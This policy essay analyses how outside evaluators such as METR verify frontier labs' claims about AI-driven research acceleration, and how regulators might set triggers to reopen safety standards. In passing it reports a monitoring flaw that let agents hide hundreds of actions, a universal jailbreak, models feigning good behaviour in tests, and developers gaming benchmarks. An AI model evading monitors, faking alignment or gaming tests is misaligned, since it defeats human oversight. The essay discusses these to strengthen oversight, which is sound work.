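An earlier review was more critical of the company's reasoning. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of the company's weaker models, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so that claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*,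 published in May, found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. That answer covered estimates of both 49% and 0.1%, so even if every respondent had chosen it, the survey could not have established that the chance was very low.

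Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Either way, the procedure was lopsided, because nobody asked the other eleven whether they wanted to reconsider. Staff were also told at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a danger level in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

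METR's most important objection was that progress could speed up enormously even if no model could fully automate research. AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people set the direction. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, mainly by using AI as an assistant, which makes the objection look well founded.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Without that outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. A reviewer who can only comment on the company's argument is therefore much less useful than one who can also test the models.

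The reviewers found the survey's loaded wording and missing answer only because Anthropic shared the questions and corresponded with them. Anyone could have objected to the sample of 16 people without that help. The review ran from 6 March to 27 April, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscount as a result. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review but did not, and it made no redactions.

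### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of the acceleration itself went further. It ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. Anthropic also contributed a good deal of labour. According to METR's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, two Anthropic researchers met the team frequently, collected data and ran analyses. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring research acceleration. An assessor needs help from people with that knowledge, but they work for the company being assessed.

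METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments beyond free use of the models, according to its *Featured Research*, and is funded by donations. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for access. *Bot Mutiny* reports METR's warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect what companies let it see in future.

Being on site let METR ask questions a reporting form would not have included. One researcher said AI help had led colleagues to try far more ideas, since a day or two of coding had previously put them off some experiments. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, according to Brinsa. An official reading a table of agent usage might never have considered this alternative explanation. METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees, so it could put models the company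 never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

An assessor on site can also re-check a sample of the company's results. Suppose a company reports that its agents completed 46% of 10,000 delegated tasks. The assessor draws 200 of them at random, has independent engineers grade them again, and finds a success rate of 36%. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 7 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. At half an hour a task, re-grading takes 100 hours of skilled work, less than most of the alternatives require. The check is worth little if the company, rather than the assessor, picks the 200 tasks.

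METR's access was limited. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores for them. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through the assessment. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the split, and nothing suggests that Anthropic feared the result. But a regulator could not use this assessment to confirm Anthropic's claim that safety monitoring takes 6% to 12% of its compute.

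### What the redactions cost

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and before publication it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted, say whether its findings depended on that material, and share its overall conclusions. It could not publish important intermediate measurements, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public version also has no acceleration figures for the separate stages of training.

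As a result, according to the statement that Chan and Huamani quote, "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". This matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. Another competent team with the same documents might have reached a different estimate, and outsiders cannot check whether it would have.

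Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day the report appeared. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said it was a trade-off the company was still weighing.

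The defence is convincing for details a rival could copy, such as which change to training produced the largest gain. It is weaker for results such as the combined effect of several causes, from which a rival could learn much less. The defence also applies only to publication, so a government official could still read the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the report, a suggestion he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

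A subpoena would produce only one report. A legislature could instead require developers to give the regulator the unredacted version of every outside assessment. If the assessments remained voluntary, though, some companies would probably agree to fewer of them.

### Embedded evaluators after the September pledges

An embedded evaluator has continuing access to a company's systems and staff, so does not have to start again with each report. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to such evaluators in his essay of 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. By early December, Anthropic's arrangement was more developed than OpenAI's.

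On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

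As written, these terms are much better than those of the eleven-week assessment, in which Anthropic could redact anything non-public. McCandlish described the two projects as separate, so the heavily redacted November report does not show how the new terms work in practice. It is also unclear whether METR could have published the missing evidence under the new terms. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic still regards information about its compute and training as commercially sensitive.

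Infobae also lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks an outside evaluator of frontier models must meet:

- the expertise to analyse the systems, and to recognise when a test has failed because a model is pretending to be well behaved
- financial and operational independence from the company
- enough access to see how the company trained its models and how the safeguards work
- freedom to publish without prior restrictions

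Anthropic's own scheme does not always meet the last condition. It has three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report on those terms. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR has reached the top tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

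Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR takes part because Anthropic invited it, whereas American bank examiners work for public agencies, banks cannot refuse them, and lying to them is a crime. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its funding from compulsory fees on the banks it examines, so it doesn't depend on donors or on any one bank's goodwill.

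Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, objects to the comparison because the team is so small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some areas unexamined. His industry sells security reviews, but the ratio of agents to reviewers supports his point. Anthropic has around 30,000 agents working at any time, or about 5,000 for each METR employee on site. Six people can check how the company supervises those agents, but they can look at only a tiny sample of what the agents do.

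OpenAI's best-documented arrangement is a pilot that ended a month before the pledges. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher for three weeks from 21 July, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and their devices never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had done so. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have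 not verified this.

Control over publication seems to be the hardest term to settle. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought a large say over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters report, carried by CNA, said Anthropic had become more open in the talks. The fear is reasonable, and evaluators can address it. METR (2026) describes a policy that sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation, and limits who knows what. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

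### Government testers, audits and inspections

A government body doesn't automatically get better access than a nonprofit. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before release and rated it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. It also tested the safeguards meant to stop the public from using those capabilities, and experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards whatever the request, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model even though the institute could not properly test the final version.

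The institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, so lack of money is unlikely to be the main explanation. Its agreements with developers are voluntary. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, points out that companies also have no duty to act on what such testers find. He does not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and the repaired safeguards may have worked well. For a standards body, the lesson is that a test before release confirms the safeguards only if the tester can repeat it on the version the company ships.

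The European Union has a stronger legal basis. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if documents do not settle whether the provider complies or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. These powers are better suited to testing a model than to examining how a company does research, which also requires interviews and internal records. A company could also dispute whether the powers cover a model it only uses internally.

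Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor will check whether the company follows its own published safety framework, which should catch a company that promises human review of certain changes and then skips it. But the auditor checks only what the framework promises. If a company promises only "appropriate oversight", an auditor can hardly find that it broke the promise, and if it never promised to measure the pace of its research, the auditor has no measurements to check. The audit requirement therefore makes it much more valuable for the law to specify what a framework must contain.

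Audits also tend to be inaccurate when companies choose and pay their auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were usually higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring factory emissions is much easier than judging an AI company's oversight, but a state could make the same three changes to AI audits.

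California's AB 1405, as passed by the Assembly in 2025, would have a state agency keep a public register of AI auditors and take reports of misconduct by them. Auditors would have to enrol before carrying out an audit that state law requires, and they could not take a job with a company within a year of auditing it. A regulator could use the register to see which auditors are available and which have a history of complaints, but enrolment would not establish that an auditor is competent. SB 53 does not require audits, so the register would matter little for frontier developers until California adds that requirement.

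### Where verification breaks down

Most of these checks share the weakness of needing the company's consent. A company can decline a request, drop a topic or choose another evaluator, even without bad intentions. Its own governance may not require a review either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can request an external review of the risk reports. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not done so for the August report by the time it came out, and he thought it should at least do so next time. METR's review went ahead because management cooperated.

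If outside checks are voluntary, the public learns most about the companies that may need checking least. The Indian Express notes that METR's acceleration report covers only Anthropic. A rival might be moving faster. Anthropic's cooperation also led to a week of headlines about how rapidly it was accelerating, which may discourage other companies from cooperating.

Checks can cover several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the danger that AI agents inside companies might go rogue. xAI and the Chinese developers did not. To get comparable results, a government would have to require every developer above a threshold to undergo the same assessment on the same terms. It could base the terms on AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations,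 to which METR staff contributed (METR's *Progress Report* (2025)).

But there may not be enough people to do the work. Teams of six at five developers would need 30 specialists who understand how companies train frontier models. At an assumed $500,000 each per year, including equipment and support, they would cost $15 million, one and a half times the budget of NIST's AI center. METR itself was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026. The EU's code of practice allows for a shortage by letting a signatory go ahead without a qualified outside evaluator if it searches early and finds none.

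The companies also recruit from the same small pool as their outside evaluators. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's assessment team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. People also move from the companies to evaluators, as METR's senior economist did from OpenAI. A long ban on such moves would keep evaluators independent but would drive many of them out of the field, so disclosure and a second reviewer may be the most that is practical for now.

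Even a thorough check can arrive too late to be useful. The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR's review appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. At 1.9 times the old rate of progress, that delay is equivalent to about seven months at the old rate. The company finished training at least two more models during those 113 days. METR's May review covered Opus 4.6 but not the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which already existed. In the OpenAI pilot, the public summary came out three months after the date of the system it described.

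Some of the delay is unavoidable, because assessors need time to find their own mistakes. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detail. But a regulator doesn't have to wait for the published review. The law could require assessors to send it a short confidential notice as soon as they think a company's published figures are seriously wrong, and to state how sure they are. In METR's case, Anthropic's private report already contained the figures behind the 1.97, so such a notice could have reached a regulator weeks before the review came out.

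## Deciding what should reopen a standard early

Early warning of a speed-up is of little use to a regulator that hasn't decided what would justify acting on it. If people start debating the response only after they see the figures, anyone who expects to dislike the response has a reason to attack the figures. A standards body can avoid some of this by setting a trigger in advance, which is a condition that reopens a standard before its scheduled review.

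### What a trigger has to specify

The example in this table is invented, and is for a code of practice with a chapter on containing AI agents.

| Element | What the drafters decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What to measure | Acceleration factor of the fastest developer |
| Level | The value that counts | 1.5 |
| Evidence | Whose figures count | The developer's quarterly return, or an outside assessor's notice |
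| Persistence | How long the value must hold | Two quarters in a row |
| Declarer | Who announces it, and by when | The agency's chief scientist, within 30 days |
| Consequence | What happens without further debate | The containment chapter reopens, with a draft due in 90 days |

The quantity used as a trigger should match the part of the standard it reopens. An acceleration factor suits tests and containment measures, which more capable models can defeat, while the amount of work agents produce matters more for a rule on human review. Drafters should be wary of waiting for full automation. A trigger tied to it would not have fired at Anthropic in October 2026, when the pace of progress had roughly doubled but people still directed the research. METR (2026) had criticised the company's February risk report for not adequately addressing acceleration short of full automation.

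Reopening a chapter imposes no new obligations, so it can rest on weaker evidence than changing a rule. A regulator could open a review based on a company's own figures, then wait for independent confirmation before adopting new text. A persistence requirement filters out one-off jumps, but in the example it also delays the response by three months.

Developers shouldn't be the ones to declare that a trigger has been met, because they have commercial reasons to wait. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Sam McCandlish is both a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer. He may be scrupulous in that role, but a public rule can't depend on that. An agency may hesitate too, since declaring a trigger creates work and annoys powerful companies. To prevent such delays, the drafters can have the review open automatically if the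 official has not ruled by the deadline.

The consequence affects how hard people will fight over the other elements. If reaching the level stopped all training, every company would dispute the measurement, and the drafters would probably set the level very high. They can set it much lower if the only consequence is a 90-day review of one chapter.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all put thresholds for automated research in their safety policies. The wording below comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Anthropic's wording is the version that applied in November 2026, as described in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

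| Developer | Threshold based on what a model can do | Threshold based on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could stand in for all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Two years of baseline progress in one year |
| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | None |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
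| Google DeepMind | Could fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at competitive cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates |

The thresholds differ so much that one company could cross its own while another moving at the same speed does not. The top of METR's confidence interval for Anthropic, 2.8, is above Anthropic's threshold of a doubling but far below OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up. Google DeepMind gives no number, so it must decide for itself what "substantially" means.

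OpenAI's framework has the strictest consequence. If a model reached Critical, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind sets lower "alert thresholds" on its tests, meant to show that a model may reach the real threshold before the next round of testing.

Anthropic's pace threshold requires the company's rate of progress to double, and doubling its researchers' productivity is not enough to meet it. The company compares its progress both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than something like more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

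Anthropic's March 2025 policy used a simpler test. The threshold was the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration, measured by comparing one year's growth in effective training compute with two years' growth at the 2018 to 2024 average rate. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. In his review of the August risk report, Mowshowitz noticed that the threshold definitions had become more detailed. The new wording makes it clearer how to distinguish a speed-up caused by AI from one caused by rapid hiring. But each condition gives people something else to dispute, and comparing progress with the fastest past period instead of the average makes the threshold harder to reach.

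If a law reopens a standard whenever a developer crosses its own threshold, the developer could postpone the review by rewriting its policy. A law that has to refer to a company threshold should name the policy's version and date.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

In the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and in a September system card it found no sustained doubling due to AI. On 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, it warned investors that it might identify a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

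On 5 November METR called it plausible that July's models had already crossed this early-warning threshold, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further about the situation in November. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, based on her reading of METR's acceleration report and Anthropic's policy.

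Anthropic agreed on 10 November, announcing in another amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible. The system card was about one model, and the policy also lets Anthropic declare the threshold met when it expects a doubling.

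Anthropic has declared that it crossed its threshold, but it is still unclear whether progress had doubled by then. METR's estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2, and its interval extends well to either side. Anthropic's forecasts might settle the question, but the company redacted forecasts for future models from METR's report, and the prospectus does not specify which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

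Chan and Huamani report that on 5 November McCandlish promised an analysis that would include where the company stood against its policy. It does not appear to have come out by early December. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the threshold in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors were told first, possibly because American securities law lets them sue over a prospectus that omits an important risk, and no comparable law covers a safety policy.

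The declaration also had few immediate consequences. For this stage, Anthropic's policy includes plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to look for threats from its staff and its models, a state it calls "eyes on everything". The company also plans to make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic had intended to take such steps by the time it reached the line. But on 10 November, the company said it was still evaluating the implications. The policy's more demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

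Anthropic got one element right by allowing expectations to count. Waiting for several models to confirm the doubling would have delayed its preparations further. But a forecast is good enough evidence for a public trigger only if the regulator can read it.

### Writing the "if-then" guidelines in advance

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP found the term "pace" too vague to act on, and in its August report proposed defining pacing as a conditional plan. Experts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company exceeded that level, the government would encourage it to move researchers and computing power into safety research, defences for society or the wider use of existing AI.

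IFP wants the federal centre CAISSI to write this plan as a set of guidelines before anyone needs it. The guidelines would include

- thresholds for unacceptable risk from an AI system that does AI research
- "if-then" commitments, in which reaching a capability or risk level triggers a safeguard or a decision about release
- the human oversight that automated research requires
- how companies should divide resources between capabilities and safety
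- how to monitor and control agents

The centre would take public input from American and foreign developers, chip companies and evaluators such as METR. IFP says it isn't claiming that automation already justifies using such a plan, and that nobody would have to follow the plan exactly. It thinks planning for the "day after" an explosive rise in capabilities is worth more than the written plan.

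IFP also argues that thresholds could help people with different forecasts agree. Someone who thinks a tenfold speed-up is impossible loses nothing by accepting strict measures that apply only at that speed-up. This is a good argument for high thresholds but not for low ones. At a threshold of 1.5 or 2, sceptics would expect the measures to apply soon or already, and would object to the burden.

The proposal is weaker as a trigger than as a contingency plan. Exceeding a risk threshold would only prompt the government to consider reallocating resources, which could take a long time. That caution is appropriate for a measure as drastic as redirecting a company's researchers. Reopening a standard is much milder, so the same guidelines could make it automatic and leave the drastic measures to judgement. IFP also doesn't propose numbers for the thresholds, so the centre would have to work them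 out on its small budget.

### Three rules applied to METR's estimate

A standards body worried about a doubling in the pace of progress could reopen its standard when the central estimate of the acceleration factor is at least 2, when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 2, or when the lower end is above 1. The table below applies each rule to METR's estimate for Anthropic and to METR's lower estimate, which pools Anthropic's models with other developers'. The interval for the pooled estimate is an assumption that keeps the same proportions as the Anthropic estimate.

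| Reopen if | Anthropic: 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | All developers: 1.4 (assumed 1.1 to 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate is at least 2 | No | No |
| Upper bound is at least 2 | Yes | Yes, barely |
| Lower bound is above 1 | Yes | Yes |

If the pooled estimate had a slightly narrower interval, with an upper bound of 1.9, the middle answer would change. The body would not reopen its standard under that rule, even though its best guess about the pace would be the same.

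According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord also gets a factor of about 1.4, for Anthropic alone, after allowing for the size of Claude Mythos's training run. He argues that the run was much bigger, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. Even if he is right, a regulator without the redacted evidence would have to choose between 1.4 and 1.9 using the public scores.

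The rule the body chooses determines which mistakes it makes. The width of METR's interval implies a typical error of about 17% in either direction. If future estimates are equally imprecise, the chance that each rule reopens the standard is roughly as follows.

| True acceleration factor | Central estimate at least 2 | Upper bound at least 2 | Lower bound above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | 1% | 2.5% |
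| 1.5 | 4% | 56% | 72% |
| 2 | 50% | 97.5% | 99% |
| 2.5 | 92% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

For a body that cares only about a doubling, reopening at a true factor of 1.5 is a false alarm. The central-estimate rule almost never raises that false alarm, but it misses half of all true doublings. The other two rules rarely miss a doubling but often raise false alarms at 1.5. If the body would also want to know about a factor of 1.5, reopening then is not a false alarm, and the lower-bound rule is clearly the best of the three.

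The body can also decide by comparing harms. If missing a doubling would do four times as much harm as an unneeded review, it should reopen the standard whenever the chance of a doubling exceeds 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Treating METR's interval as a rough probability distribution gives a chance of a little under 40% that the true factor was at least 2. The body should therefore reopen the standard, even though the best guess is below 2. Waiting would make sense only if the body thought a missed doubling would do less than about one and a half times as much harm as an unneeded review.

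Requiring two estimates in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if the estimates were independent. At a true factor of 1.5, a single estimate would satisfy the upper-bound rule 56% of the time, and two independent estimates would both satisfy it 31% of the time. But successive quarterly estimates are far from independent, because they use the same index and mostly the same models. If Mythos distorts one quarter's estimate, it will probably distort the next.

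Companies can influence any rule that depends on an estimate. The estimate for Anthropic was 1.7 before METR added unreleased models, so a company could lower its factor by keeping its best models out of the data. It could also choose benchmarks on which its models are improving slowly, or argue for a baseline period in which it was fast. Withholding data also widens the interval, which makes the lower bound less likely to stay above 1 and the upper bound more likely to reach 2. Secrecy therefore helps a company avoid a review under the lower-bound rule, while under the upper-bound rule the company would have to share more data to avoid one. This is a good reason to prefer the upper-bound rule when companies control the evidence.

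### Thirteen months of lag

METR dates the speed-up to October 2025 and published its finding on 5 November 2026, 12 to 13 months later. At 1.9 times the old rate, those months brought about as much progress as two years would have before. If the body had then needed nine months to replace its text, the new text would have arrived about 22 months after the speed-up, a period with as much progress as about three and a half years at the old rate.

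The assessment took only 11 weeks and publication another week. About ten months had already passed when METR started, so a faster assessment would have saved little time. Having somebody watch the figures all along would have helped the body much more.

Some delay is unavoidable, because an analyst can't tell that a trend has steepened until several models have come out. In Anthropic's April 2026 figures, with the break at November 2025, the new trend rises about 1.1 points a month faster than the old one. If single models often score 5 points above or below the trend, the difference takes about four and a half months to exceed that scatter. Anyone outside the company has to wait longer, because they can't see the scores of unreleased models.

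Those figures implied a factor of 1.86 about seven months before METR's report. They depended too heavily on the choice of break to justify changing a rule, but they would have been enough to start a review if the trigger had provisionally accepted a company's own figures.

A body can also allow for the lag by setting the trigger below the level it cares about. Suppose it wants to know before the true factor reaches 2, and the factor is growing by half each year. Over a 13-month lag the factor grows by about 1.55 times, so the trigger should be 2 / 1.55, or about 1.3. If continuous monitoring cut the lag to five months, the body could raise the trigger to 1.7 and have fewer false alarms. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are based on similar reasoning.

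### Triggers that need no estimate

An incident can reopen a standard within days, and nobody has to agree on a growth rate first. The condition for reopening should refer to a safeguard in the standard. For instance, if an agent gets past a network barrier that the standard requires, the provision on network barriers reopens. This focuses the review on the safeguard that failed and keeps a minor incident from reopening the whole standard. The drawback is that the harm may already have happened by the time the review starts.

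A developer can avoid an incident trigger by describing the event as a software bug or a human configuration error, or by looking less hard for incidents. Drafters can counter the relabelling by basing the trigger on what happened, such as a connection to an unapproved address, rather than on why it happened. They can reduce the incentive not to look by counting reports from victims, employees and outside researchers as well as the developer's own.

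A standard could also be reopened when a test it relies on becomes saturated, meaning the best models succeed at nearly everything on it. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had reached that point by August 2026, according to ai.rud.is. High scores on a saturated test can't distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one. A score above 90% by any developer's model could automatically require the body to replace the test and, until it did, bar companies from citing the old one as evidence that a model was safe.

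The body should check a test's answer key before it sets the trigger level. If the key is wrong on 6% of the questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score 94%, and a trigger at 95% might never fire.

Developers can exploit such a trigger in two ways. A developer that wants to keep an easy test can hold its reported score at 89% by giving the model too little time or poor software. If it wants to drop an inconvenient test, it can train its models on similar questions until they saturate the test, whether or not they have improved at the real task. Both tactics are harder if an outside tester runs the model and keeps some of the questions secret.

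Changes in internal deployment give the earliest notice. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in an essay of 30 November that Anthropic now bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety research. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents this and his other principles as a minimum for legislation.

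The rule doesn't require anyone to estimate acceleration or identify its cause, because the wait begins when training ends. A standards body could use the same event as its trigger. A 60-to-90-day wait is too short for nine months of drafting, but testers could use it to find out whether the new model defeats the safeguards in force, and the body could then reopen only the provisions that failed.

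A trigger on every new frontier model might fire too often, though. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, or about one every nine days. The body would have to run a short check on each model first and hold a full review only if the check found a problem. It also needs to define "advances the frontier" so that a company can't avoid a review by splitting one large improvement into ten small updates. It could do this by comparing each version with the last one that testers checked, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

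The exemption for safety work is harder to police. A model that makes training more reliable might be doing safety research, capabilities research or both, and the company decides how to label the work. A regulator could require the company to log every exempt project and have an embedded evaluator check a sample. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, has two other objections to Amodei's plan. He thinks the regulator is its single point of failure, because Amodei has not explained what would hold the officials accountable, and that rules designed for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents shut others out. Both concerns are weaker if the agency can only reopen a standard and can't stop research.

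Other changes inside a company could serve as triggers, such as agents being allowed for the first time to start a large training run without a person's approval. The company's permission list would show the change. The company could avoid the trigger by keeping a human approver who accepts everything, so the condition should also cover approval that has become a formality.

The more triggers a body adopts, the more false alarms it should expect. With four triggers, each with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. That is tolerable if each trigger reopens a single provision. If each one reopened the whole standard, companies would face an unneeded general revision about every three years, and the body would soon look for ways to ignore its triggers.

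## Revising a standard quickly and fairly

A trigger can reopen a provision within days, but the old text stays in force until somebody replaces it. If replacing it takes nine months, then by METR's central estimate AI will have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in 17 months. Legislators can shorten the delay by deciding in advance which parts of a standard can change without a new law, and who can change them.

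### Tools for changing part of a standard

| Tool | Who changes the text | Real case | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty in law, numbers in a technical document | A technical committee | China's rules for generative AI | About six months from law to numbers |
| Delegated act | The European Commission, subject to a veto | Researchers' access to platform data | A year from published draft to entry into force |
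| Official guidance | The agency | EU guidelines on general-purpose models | Three months from consultation to publication |
| Code of practice | Independent experts | EU General-Purpose AI Code | Just over nine months |
| Short-lived specification | A standards committee | ISO/PAS 21448, on driver-assistance systems | Replaced after about three and a half years |
| Expiry date | Nobody, because the text lapses | US emergency ban on fentanyl variants | Two years, unless extended |
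| "State of the art" duty | Nobody, because the meaning changes | German nuclear licensing | No revision needed |

China sets out the duties of generative AI providers in one document and the numerical thresholds for testing their models in another. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark 2023, updated for a law journal in 2026) describes measures of August 2023 that tell providers to prevent discrimination and protect national security, among other duties. A technical committee then wrote the tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, with at least 500 test questions of each kind. The committee can change these percentages without amending the measures. But the percentages also determine how much harmless speech a model may block, so changing them is more than a technical decision.

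The number can stay in the law itself if the European Commission can amend it by delegated act. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold for systemic risk this way when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". A delegated act can change only non-essential parts of a law, so the Commission could move the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations but could not abolish the duty to assess systemic risk. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and, under *Article 97*, then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

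A duty to act "when necessary" is easy to postpone. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal note that prioritized a review of the compute threshold for 2026 and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. In July 2026, legislators set a stricter duty, requiring the Commission to adopt delegated acts on overlapping rules for AI in regulated products by 2 August 2027 (amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

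Guidance is faster because it only explains how an agency will apply the law. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Act does not set this threshold, and the Commission can change it by publishing new guidelines. However, a court may read the Act differently, which would leave a company that followed the guidelines with little protection.

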